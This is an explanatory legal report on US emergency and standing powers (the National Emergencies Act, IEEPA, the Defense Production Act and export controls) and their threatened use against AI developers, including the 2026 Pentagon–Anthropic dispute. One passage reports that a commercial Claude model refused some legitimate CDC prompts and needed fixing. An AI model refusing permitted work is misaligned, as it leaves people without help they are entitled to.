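# US Emergency Powers Over Advanced AI

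## What is a US emergency power, and who can stop its misuse?

In US law, an emergency power is one that a statute gives the president only after someone declares or finds a stated kind of emergency, war or threat. A standing power is one that the executive branch may use at any time. Over the past century Congress has given presidents many of both, and several apply to private companies. Various laws let a president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, freeze a firm's dealings with foreigners, or require a license to export a technology. Since 2023 officials have used or threatened to use some of these laws against companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

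### The need for a legal source

The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. The leading case on what a president can do without them is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of steel for weapons. No statute authorized the seizure, and Truman relied on the general powers of the presidency. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. The majority held that such an order needs a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman's order had neither.

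Lawyers remember the case mostly for a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done about the matter. A president who acts with Congress's express or implied authorization has the most power, and a challenger will usually lose. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. A president who acts against the express or implied will of Congress has the least power, and wins only if the Constitution bars Congress from controlling the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such a crisis.

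So in any dispute over an order to a company, lawyers first look for a statute that authorizes it. Congress has passed many. The Congressional Research Service report *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) describes how presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often acted first in a crisis and asked Congress to ratify their actions afterwards, at the risk of impeachment and personal liability. Woodrow Wilson preferred to get permission in advance. Between 1916 and the end of 1917, Congress passed 22 statutes that let the president take control of private property for the war, and delegating power in advance became the normal practice.

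### Which laws are emergency powers

The main laws that a president could turn on an AI company fall on both sides of the line.

| Law | Type | What triggers it | What it permits | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (NEA), 1976 | Procedure for emergency powers | The president declares a national emergency | Nothing by itself; it opens powers in other statutes | Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it |
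| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | Emergency | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | Blocking or regulating transactions with a foreign interest | With the emergency |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | Emergency | A proclamation of war or threat of war; for radio, lesser emergencies too | Closing or taking over communications facilities | For wire facilities, at the latest six months after the war or threat ends |
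| Defense Production Act (DPA), 1950 | Mostly standing | A finding that the step serves the national defense | Putting defense orders first, allocating goods and services, funding production, gathering industrial information | Most of it lapses on a date in the statute unless Congress extends it |
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 2018 | Standing | No emergency; the government lists the items it controls | Requiring a license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals | No expiry date |
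| Atomic Energy Act of 1954, secrecy rules | Standing | No emergency; the subject matter is enough | Restricting nuclear weapons information from the moment it exists | No expiry date; the government can declassify |

The two types overlap in places. The DPA is mostly a standing law, but one provision lets the president waive the limits on directing investment into domestic industry, on the sole condition that a national emergency exists. President Donald Trump used the energy emergency of January 2025 to invoke this provision, according to *One Emergency After Another*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare (Diamond, 2026). Export controls have had a permanent statute since 2018, but for long periods before that, presidents kept the export regulations in force by declaring emergencies. Trump renewed the 2001 declaration as recently as August 2025.

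### How the National Emergencies Act works

By the 1970s there were hundreds of emergency statutes, and presidents had little reason to end an emergency they had declared. Four plainly obsolete emergencies were still in effect, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. One was declared by Truman in 1950 for the Korean War, and the government was using it to help fight in Vietnam. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act (NEA) in 1976 to fix these problems.

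The president can declare a national emergency without anyone else's approval, but must send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The president must also name the statutes he intends to use, either in the declaration or in later orders. A declaration allows the president to use only the powers in particular statutes, not a general power to deal with the crisis. In 2025, for example, Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C. after a 30-day legal limit ran out. As Goitein (2025) observed in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, none of the powers that a declaration makes available relates to that police force.

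While the emergency lasts, the president reports to Congress every six months on what it has cost. The emergency lapses on each anniversary unless the president has published a notice of renewal. These notices are short. In the one for the September 11 attacks, reprinted in the 2024 version of the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, President Joe Biden said that the emergency must continue because the terrorist threat continued. Some experts cited by Casey and colleagues think the yearly review has become a formality, and an emergency over Iran that began in 1995 provides a small piece of evidence for this. In 2018 its renewal notice came late, so the emergency technically lapsed for two months, but the government kept renewing it as before, most recently in March 2026.

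The last step is termination. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*, a case about an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, who had been allowed to stay in the country until the House of Representatives voted on its own to cancel that permission. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. That reasoning invalidated every "legislative veto" of the same design, including the one in the 1976 Act.

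In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so a president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of a little over a third of one chamber. Before *Chadha*, that took a majority of one chamber.

### The border wall, 2019

For example, after Congress repeatedly refused to provide the money Trump wanted for a wall, he declared a national emergency over the southern border on February 15, 2019. He invoked, among other statutes, one that lets the military redirect construction funds. He told reporters, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." According to Goitein, unlawful crossings were then near a 40-year low.

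Congress voted to end the emergency, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, and in March the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn. Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate's override vote in October failed 53 to 36, seven votes short. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the two failed overrides to show that Congress "proved powerless to stop him." The ACLU's *It's Past Time Congress Reined in the President's Emergency Powers* adds that Congress had never mustered the necessary supermajority against any president.

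An election ended the emergency. Trump renewed it on January 15, 2021, and Biden terminated it when he took office five days later. Trump declared it again on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office.

A joint resolution can end an emergency if the president agrees to sign it. Congress passed one to end the national emergency over COVID-19, and Biden signed it in April 2023. That is the only emergency to have ended this way in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list with 91 entries by June 24, 2026. A check that needs the consent of the person it is meant to restrain is very weak, and the Brennan Center's criticism starts from this weakness.

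### The Brennan Center's case

Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's program on liberty and national security, has made most of the argument. Goitein counts 137 statutory provisions that a president can use after declaring a national emergency. The Center's older guide listed 123, plus 13 that require a declaration by Congress, and the Center keeps a database of the provisions by subject. They range from agriculture to military deployment, and the ones that worry Goitein most include powers to shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and control domestic transport. Diamond says nearly 100 of the provisions have no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself.

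Declared emergencies can also last for decades. Of the 91 declarations on the Brennan Center's list, presidents declared or renewed at least 47 in the twelve months to June 24, 2026. The oldest of these dates from November 1979 and was declared over the seizure of American hostages in Iran.

The NEA does not define "emergency," so Goitein judges presidents by the word's ordinary meaning, a sudden and unexpected crisis that calls for immediate action. Most met that standard reasonably well until 2019. Apart from sanctions under IEEPA, Goitein finds only five declarations before that year, all responding to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. After the 2019 border wall declaration, Biden tried in 2022 to cancel student debt under an emergency power, but the Supreme Court blocked him. Trump then made nine declarations in the first eight months of his second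 term. Goitein thinks almost all of these were used to get around Congress on ordinary policy.

Diamond reaches a similar conclusion by counting documents. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any predecessor this century did in a whole presidency. The count is crude because it includes any executive order or proclamation that contains the word "emergency" and leaves out what agencies do on the president's instructions. The energy emergency is better evidence because we can compare the administration's stated reason with its conduct. Trump declared that the country produced too little energy, and his administration then worked to block wind power, which contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity in 2025.

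The Brennan Center's critique also covers presidential emergency action documents, which are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials draft in advance so that a president can sign them as soon as a crisis comes. The practice began under President Dwight Eisenhower as part of planning for nuclear war. According to the Center, there were 56 of these documents in 2017, up from 48 a couple of decades earlier. The government has never declassified one, none has leaked, and the Center has found no evidence that any committee of Congress has read them.

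Outsiders know about the drafts only from papers that discuss them. Past versions would have suspended habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court), imposed forms of martial law, and authorized censorship of the news. The Brennan Center (2022) reported that, in response to its freedom of information requests, the George W. Bush Presidential Library released over 500 pages from reviews of the drafts in 2004, 2006 and 2008 but withheld another 6,000. None of this reveals what the current drafts contain. A draft does not create authority, because under *Youngstown* even a signed order needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution. The greater danger is that a president could act on a doubtful legal theory before any legislator or judge had been able to examine it.

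Goitein's 2025 essay covers the border, tariffs, deportations, troops in American cities and fears for elections, but does not mention AI. The Center's list of emergencies records one connection to AI. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI amended an emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Where reform stands

The Center's main remedy is to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. The House's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would end a declaration after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution of approval, in which it could strike individual powers from the president's list. Every yearly renewal would need another resolution. If Congress declined to approve, the president could not declare a new emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. The bill also limits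 debate and forces resolutions out of committee after ten days, so that party leaders could not block them by delaying. By October 2025, according to Goitein, House leaders had blocked every attempt to end one of Trump's emergencies, although the NEA entitles any member to force a vote.

Such a rule would very probably have stopped the border wall emergency in mid-March 2019, since both chambers voted to end it.

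The idea has support from both parties but has never become law. In 2019, fifteen senators of both parties asked their leaders to schedule a vote on an earlier version. In 2024, a House committee approved the reform by unanimous voice vote and a Senate committee passed the same provisions 13 to 1, according to a coalition letter published by the Niskanen Center. Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced it on August 20, 2026 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval*, 2026). It has not passed, and it will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027 unless both chambers act before then.

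Advocates are still pressing for reform. *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser 2026), which the Center published in October 2026, calls for stronger checks on the presidency. In November, *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin 2026) urged Congress to start enacting limits. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that narrows his powers. Reform would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, the same obstacle that *Chadha* created for ending a single emergency.

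### What defenders of the system can reply

The oldest defense of emergency powers is speed, because a crisis may not wait for two chambers to deliberate. Goitein accepts this and describes the proper role of emergency powers as allowing temporary action until Congress has time to respond. The 30-day rule still allows such action, so the need for speed justifies the first weeks of an emergency far better than its fortieth year. A stronger objection to the bill is that a deadlocked Congress might let a real emergency lapse, since the bill suspends the deadline only when Congress is physically unable to meet. The Congressional Budget Office thought this unlikely. FAS (2019) reported that, in assessing the 2019 version, the office expected Congress to approve most declarations.

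A different reply is that the count of open emergencies exaggerates the problem. Nearly all of them rest on IEEPA, the legal basis of most US economic sanctions, and sanctions against a hostile government may reasonably last for decades. Congress seems content with this. It has told presidents many times to use IEEPA, and until 2023 it had never tried to end an emergency that invoked the law, as Casey and colleagues note. Some scholars conclude that such emergencies have become a normal way to carry out what Congress wants, while others see unchecked executive power over the economy.

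The reformers have largely conceded the point in practice, since their bill exempts any emergency that relies on IEEPA alone. An earlier coalition letter, the Project On Government Oversight's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*, listed the exemption among the bill's features. The exemption considerably limits the reform, because the present rules would still govern most of the emergencies now open and any future order that used only IEEPA against a company.

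Defenders can also point to the courts, whose record is better than the critique might suggest. Judges rarely review whether an emergency exists, and often treat it as a political question outside their competence. They are much more willing to consider whether the statute allows what the president did. The Supreme Court stopped Biden's debt cancellation on that ground, as well as Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. Lower courts have sometimes examined the facts more closely. A Trump-appointed judge in Oregon blocked the deployment of National Guard troops in Portland after finding that the president's account of events there did not match the facts.

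How far this protection extends is uncertain, because the justices disagree about how strictly to read a president's powers in matters of foreign affairs or national security. In the tariff case, three of them applied the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of vast economic or political significance. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the expectation that courts will defer to them has encouraged administrations to present domestic economic policy as a security matter in court.

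If a statute's only condition for using a power is a declared emergency, and courts will not review the declaration, they have no legal standard for testing the president's act. Diamond uses the DPA waiver as an example and proposes that when an administration has a record of misleading courts, they examine its stated reasons more closely, with evidentiary hearings and wider access to documents. The Supreme Court did something similar when it rejected the first Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

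Finally, Congress controls the money. It can refuse to fund an emergency program or attach conditions to an agency's budget. Goitein lists both among the tools legislators already have, but saw little sign in 2025 that the majority would use them. Control over funding matters most when a president's plan is expensive, and ordering a private company to stop doing something costs the Treasury very little. Even an expensive project can go ahead without Congress's approval. In 2019, after Congress had refused the money for the wall, Trump used the emergency to take it from military construction.

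## Can the Defense Production Act force an AI developer to work for the government?

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the government can force a developer to serve it before other customers if it wants a product the developer already sells, on the developer's usual terms. It is much less clear whether officials can remove terms they dislike, and they have a weak case for making a company build something new. No court has decided any of these questions for AI. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

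### What the Act allows

The DPA's powers to compel are in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. § 4511. Under subsection (a), the president can require a company to perform a government contract before all its other work. A contract with this priority is called a "rated order." He can also require a company to accept a rated order if he finds the company capable of doing the work. Finally, he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities," which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions.

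The government routinely issues rated orders under the Act's priority power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the Act's workhorse and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. The government has used the allocation power less often, including to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and, under the Trump and Biden administrations, to redirect vaccines and test kits during the pandemic. James Baker, a former military appeals judge who has studied the Act, found that officials have otherwise rarely used the allocation power in seventy years.

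These are standing powers, so the president only has to deem the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The Act defines national defense to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Biden used the Act in 2022 to increase the supply of baby formula. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026, Cato Institute) argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the definition until the law became a general tool for intervening in the economy.

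Subsection (b) narrowly limits these powers. The president may use them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause real hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as conditions on any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market. A rated order to one AI company would not require them. Even if the government took most of the company's computing capacity, the requirement might not protect its other customers, because subsection (b) covers only "material," and access to a model over the internet looks more like a service.

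Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and a company can turn them down. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. Title VII contains the definitions and general provisions, including a power to demand information from industry, which the government used when it first applied the DPA to AI developers.

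### The reporting rules of 2023

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop very large AI models. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

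Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how those weights were secured. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The order counted a cluster as large if fast networking linked its machines and its theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they use only part of the theoretical speed.

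Republicans called the rules overreach. Title VII lets the president gather information to administer the DPA, but critics argued that the order used this power to begin regulating AI safety, which Congress had never authorized. Defenders could answer that the Act expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and that a military planning to depend on AI needs to know whether the models are secure and reliable. This argument is stronger for the reports on clusters and stolen weights than for general safety testing.

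The courts never settled the matter. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The statute has not changed, so another president could try to bring the reports back with a new order while Title VII remains in force.

### The threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop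 those two prohibitions. The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. On February 24, 2026, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

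### Three possible orders

Hegseth did not describe the order he had in mind, and the legal analysis depends heavily on what it would have demanded. If the Pentagon had only wanted faster access to the version of Claude it was already using, Anthropic would have had to serve its requests before other customers'. Rozenshtein treats this authority as well established. The product exists, the government would be buying it on the usual terms, and Congress plainly authorized priority orders, so the major questions doctrine gives the company little help. A First Amendment claim would also be weak, since Anthropic would be selling the same model under the same policy.

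The Pentagon wanted Claude without the two contractual limits. It could argue that this is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. The facts in the California case support this argument fairly well. Anthropic restricts military use only by contract, with no technical means of enforcement, and cannot see how the military uses the model. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it has never offered an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is asking for a new product.

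A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), gives Anthropic some support because it lets a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in its military policy from the start. But Commerce can direct the supplier to accept the order anyway, so the protection depends on the same executive branch that wants the order filled. The government could also use its allocation power instead of its priority power, and the statute lets the president allocate under "such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

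The major questions doctrine makes the outcome harder to predict. A court might be as skeptical of a broad new application of the rarely used allocation power as three justices were of Trump's emergency tariffs. But the DPA is explicitly a law for directing private industry, so it is difficult to argue that Congress never meant to authorize compulsion. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language favors the government, which seems right for an order that doesn't require changes to the model.

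Removing the contract terms might not give the Pentagon what it wanted, because a model can also refuse requests because of its training. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon could therefore have gone further and ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions.

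The company's case is much stronger here. Anthropic trains a new model to replace a finished one rather than updating it like ordinary software. A retrained Claude therefore looks like a new product, and § 700.13(c) lets a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed." The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Federal agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that companies must accept contracts for things they do not normally make. Baker answers that if Congress had intended the Act to reach that far, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The major questions doctrine also supports the company's position.

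The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. The DPA expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would start from a better position against Anthropic than it had against Apple.

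Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question that the other two orders mostly avoid. If choosing how a model behaves is editorial judgment, an order to train out the model's objections to autonomous weapons would compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes. It is still unclear whether it covers training an AI model.

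A company that received one of these orders would probably not defy it outright. Willful refusal is a crime that carries a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but its executives would have reason to worry about prison. Bullock expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

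### What the Pentagon did instead

Hegseth did not issue a DPA order. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a standing power that Congress created to let the Pentagon keep saboteurs out of its sensitive computer systems.

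Hegseth also made a designation under another statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, it had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and so far the results conflict.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the § 3252 designation in March and ruled it unlawful on August 27. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to make contractors boycott Anthropic in work unrelated to sensitive systems. Lin used the DPA threat as evidence against the government, because Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger to national security. On March 4, after the designation had been signed, a senior Pentagon official was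 still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here."

On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit voted 2-1 to uphold the Pentagon's § 4713 designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for a forecast.

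Neither court had to decide what the DPA permits. But Lin's ruling suggests that a future DPA order meant to punish a company for its opinions could be struck down for that reason, even if the Act authorized its terms.

### Does the threat matter more than the order?

Rozenshtein argued the day after the February meeting that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, not a win in court, and that the uncertainty of the law might help him. Baker had made a similar point about the DPA in general, that having a power potentially available can be enough leverage. One practical reason to believe this is that a company can ask a judge to block an order, but it is much harder to sue over a warning in a meeting, because courts generally review only an agency's final actions.

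The Anthropic case does not support the argument, at least for the DPA. Anthropic refused despite the threat. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but they did so before Hegseth's warning, so the warning cannot explain their decision. The government did the most damage through its power as a customer. Within days of Trump's post, agencies across the government were cutting off access to Claude.

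A second episode involved Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered using the DPA to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act gives the president no power over a company's personnel. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* reports that an administration official told the *Washington Post* the Act could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work. A Pentagon official denied the discussions took place and said "no such proposal was made" by Hegseth, Feinberg or the under secretary.

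The board did reinstate Huang, but even if the *Post*'s account is right, it does not show that the directors knew about the idea. They also had other reasons to act. Vice President JD Vance had helped get them assurances that the administration did not regard Huang as a national security threat. If officials did consider the plan, it would be a clearer abuse than the threat to Anthropic, because in that case the Pentagon at least wanted the product.

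Public evidence probably understates how well threats to use the DPA work, since a company that gives in quietly has no reason to announce it. The claim that threatening to use the DPA matters more than using it is plausible but unproven.

### When the Act expires

The DPA's expiry dates give Congress regular chances to change the law. Its main powers lapsed at the end of September 2025, as a government shutdown began, and Congress did not revive them until November. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, the powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress then extended them to December 11, 2026, in section 2004 of a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), which the president signed on September 2.

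Congress had not extended the Act again by December 7, when *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026) reported that negotiators had ended the weekend without a funding deal. A renewal attached to the next stopgap might also be short. The White House wanted funding to run through March 31, and some Democrats preferred February, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). If the powers lapse, the president cannot issue new Title I orders until Congress restores them.

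A longer renewal, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), is pending in the House and would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The bill would allow the president to use Title I powers only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says this could restrict the use of Title I, which now depends on the president's discretion.

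The restriction may be much narrower than it sounds. The bill as introduced puts the new condition in subsection (b), which covers control of the civilian market, so a court could well find that it does not apply to a rated order sent to a single developer. Even if it does apply, a president could meet it by declaring an emergency. Another clause could weaken a developer's position by letting agencies waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. A company's right to reject an order for something it does not make exists only in a regulation, so agencies might be able to waive it.

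## Can sanctions law and export controls decide who may use an AI model?

Sanctions law and export controls can cut foreigners off from an AI model in some cases, though the legal basis is weaker than the government has assumed. Sanctions law covers services but exempts information. Export law has no such exemption, but it covers goods, software and technology that someone sends or reveals to a foreigner, and a chatbot user receives only answers, not the model itself. In June 2026 the Commerce Department still used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers, including Americans.

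### What IEEPA allows

Most US sanctions rest on IEEPA. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block, regulate or prohibit foreign exchange transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Usually the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts a person or firm on a list, after which banks freeze their assets and Americans must stop dealing with them. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, compared with one year and $10,000 under the DPA.

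An American developer's main protection is that IEEPA requires a foreign interest. The law gives the president no power over a sale by an American company to an American customer if no foreigner has an interest in it. But courts read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because its money was meant to benefit foreigners. The government would have a much harder case against an AI company with a few foreign shareholders. OFAC automatically extends sanctions from shareholders to a company only if sanctioned persons own at least half of it.

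A developer's foreign business is more exposed to sanctions. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services," according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so a president could plausibly try to extend them to AI model access.

Commerce has also tried to use IEEPA to find out who the foreign customers are. In January 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule relied on the emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015. Commerce had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, one of the rule's two main sources of authority.

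### Information and tariffs

Congress amended IEEPA in 1988 and 1994 to stop presidents from using it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of information and "informational materials" such as books, films and news. The best-known test of this exemption came in 2020, when Trump invoked IEEPA against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department moved to ban app stores from offering TikTok and American firms from hosting it. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app store ban in September and the other restrictions in December. Between those rulings, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia ruled for three people who earned money from their TikTok videos. Both judges thought that the videos were informational materials and that the government could not get around the exemption by regulating the business dealings that delivered them.

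An AI developer could make a similar argument, since a model's answers are text, images and code. But it would have a harder time than TikTok, because OFAC interprets the exemption as covering only works that already exist, and a model generates its answer after the customer asks. The exemption also excludes some material that the government controls to stop terrorism or the spread of weapons. No court has decided how the exemption applies to AI.

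The Supreme Court set another limit in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the law to put tariffs on imports from most countries. The law lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority did not think this word included a power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

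The ruling would do little to help an AI company challenge an order to stop serving a foreign country, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions. It would help much more if a president tried to impose a fee on foreign users.

### How export controls work

Export controls also depended on IEEPA for most of the years from 1994 to 2018, because the temporary Export Administration Act of 1979 had lapsed. ECRA, which replaced that act, lets Commerce restrict exports without an emergency, and IEEPA's exemption for informational materials does not apply to those restrictions.

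The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. It lists sensitive items, and exporters must determine whether they need a license based on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export." If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague, for example, the law treats this as an export to China. US permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

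BIS can also impose a control on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Nvidia received some about its chips as recently as 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters usually concern particular customers suspected of links to weapons programs.

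A company has fewer ways than usual to challenge such a letter. Congress exempted most decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to take public comments on new rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. The company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

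Until 2026, the government applied export controls to AI almost entirely through chips. The one exception was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put some model weights on the control list. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation."

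### The June 2026 directive

Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

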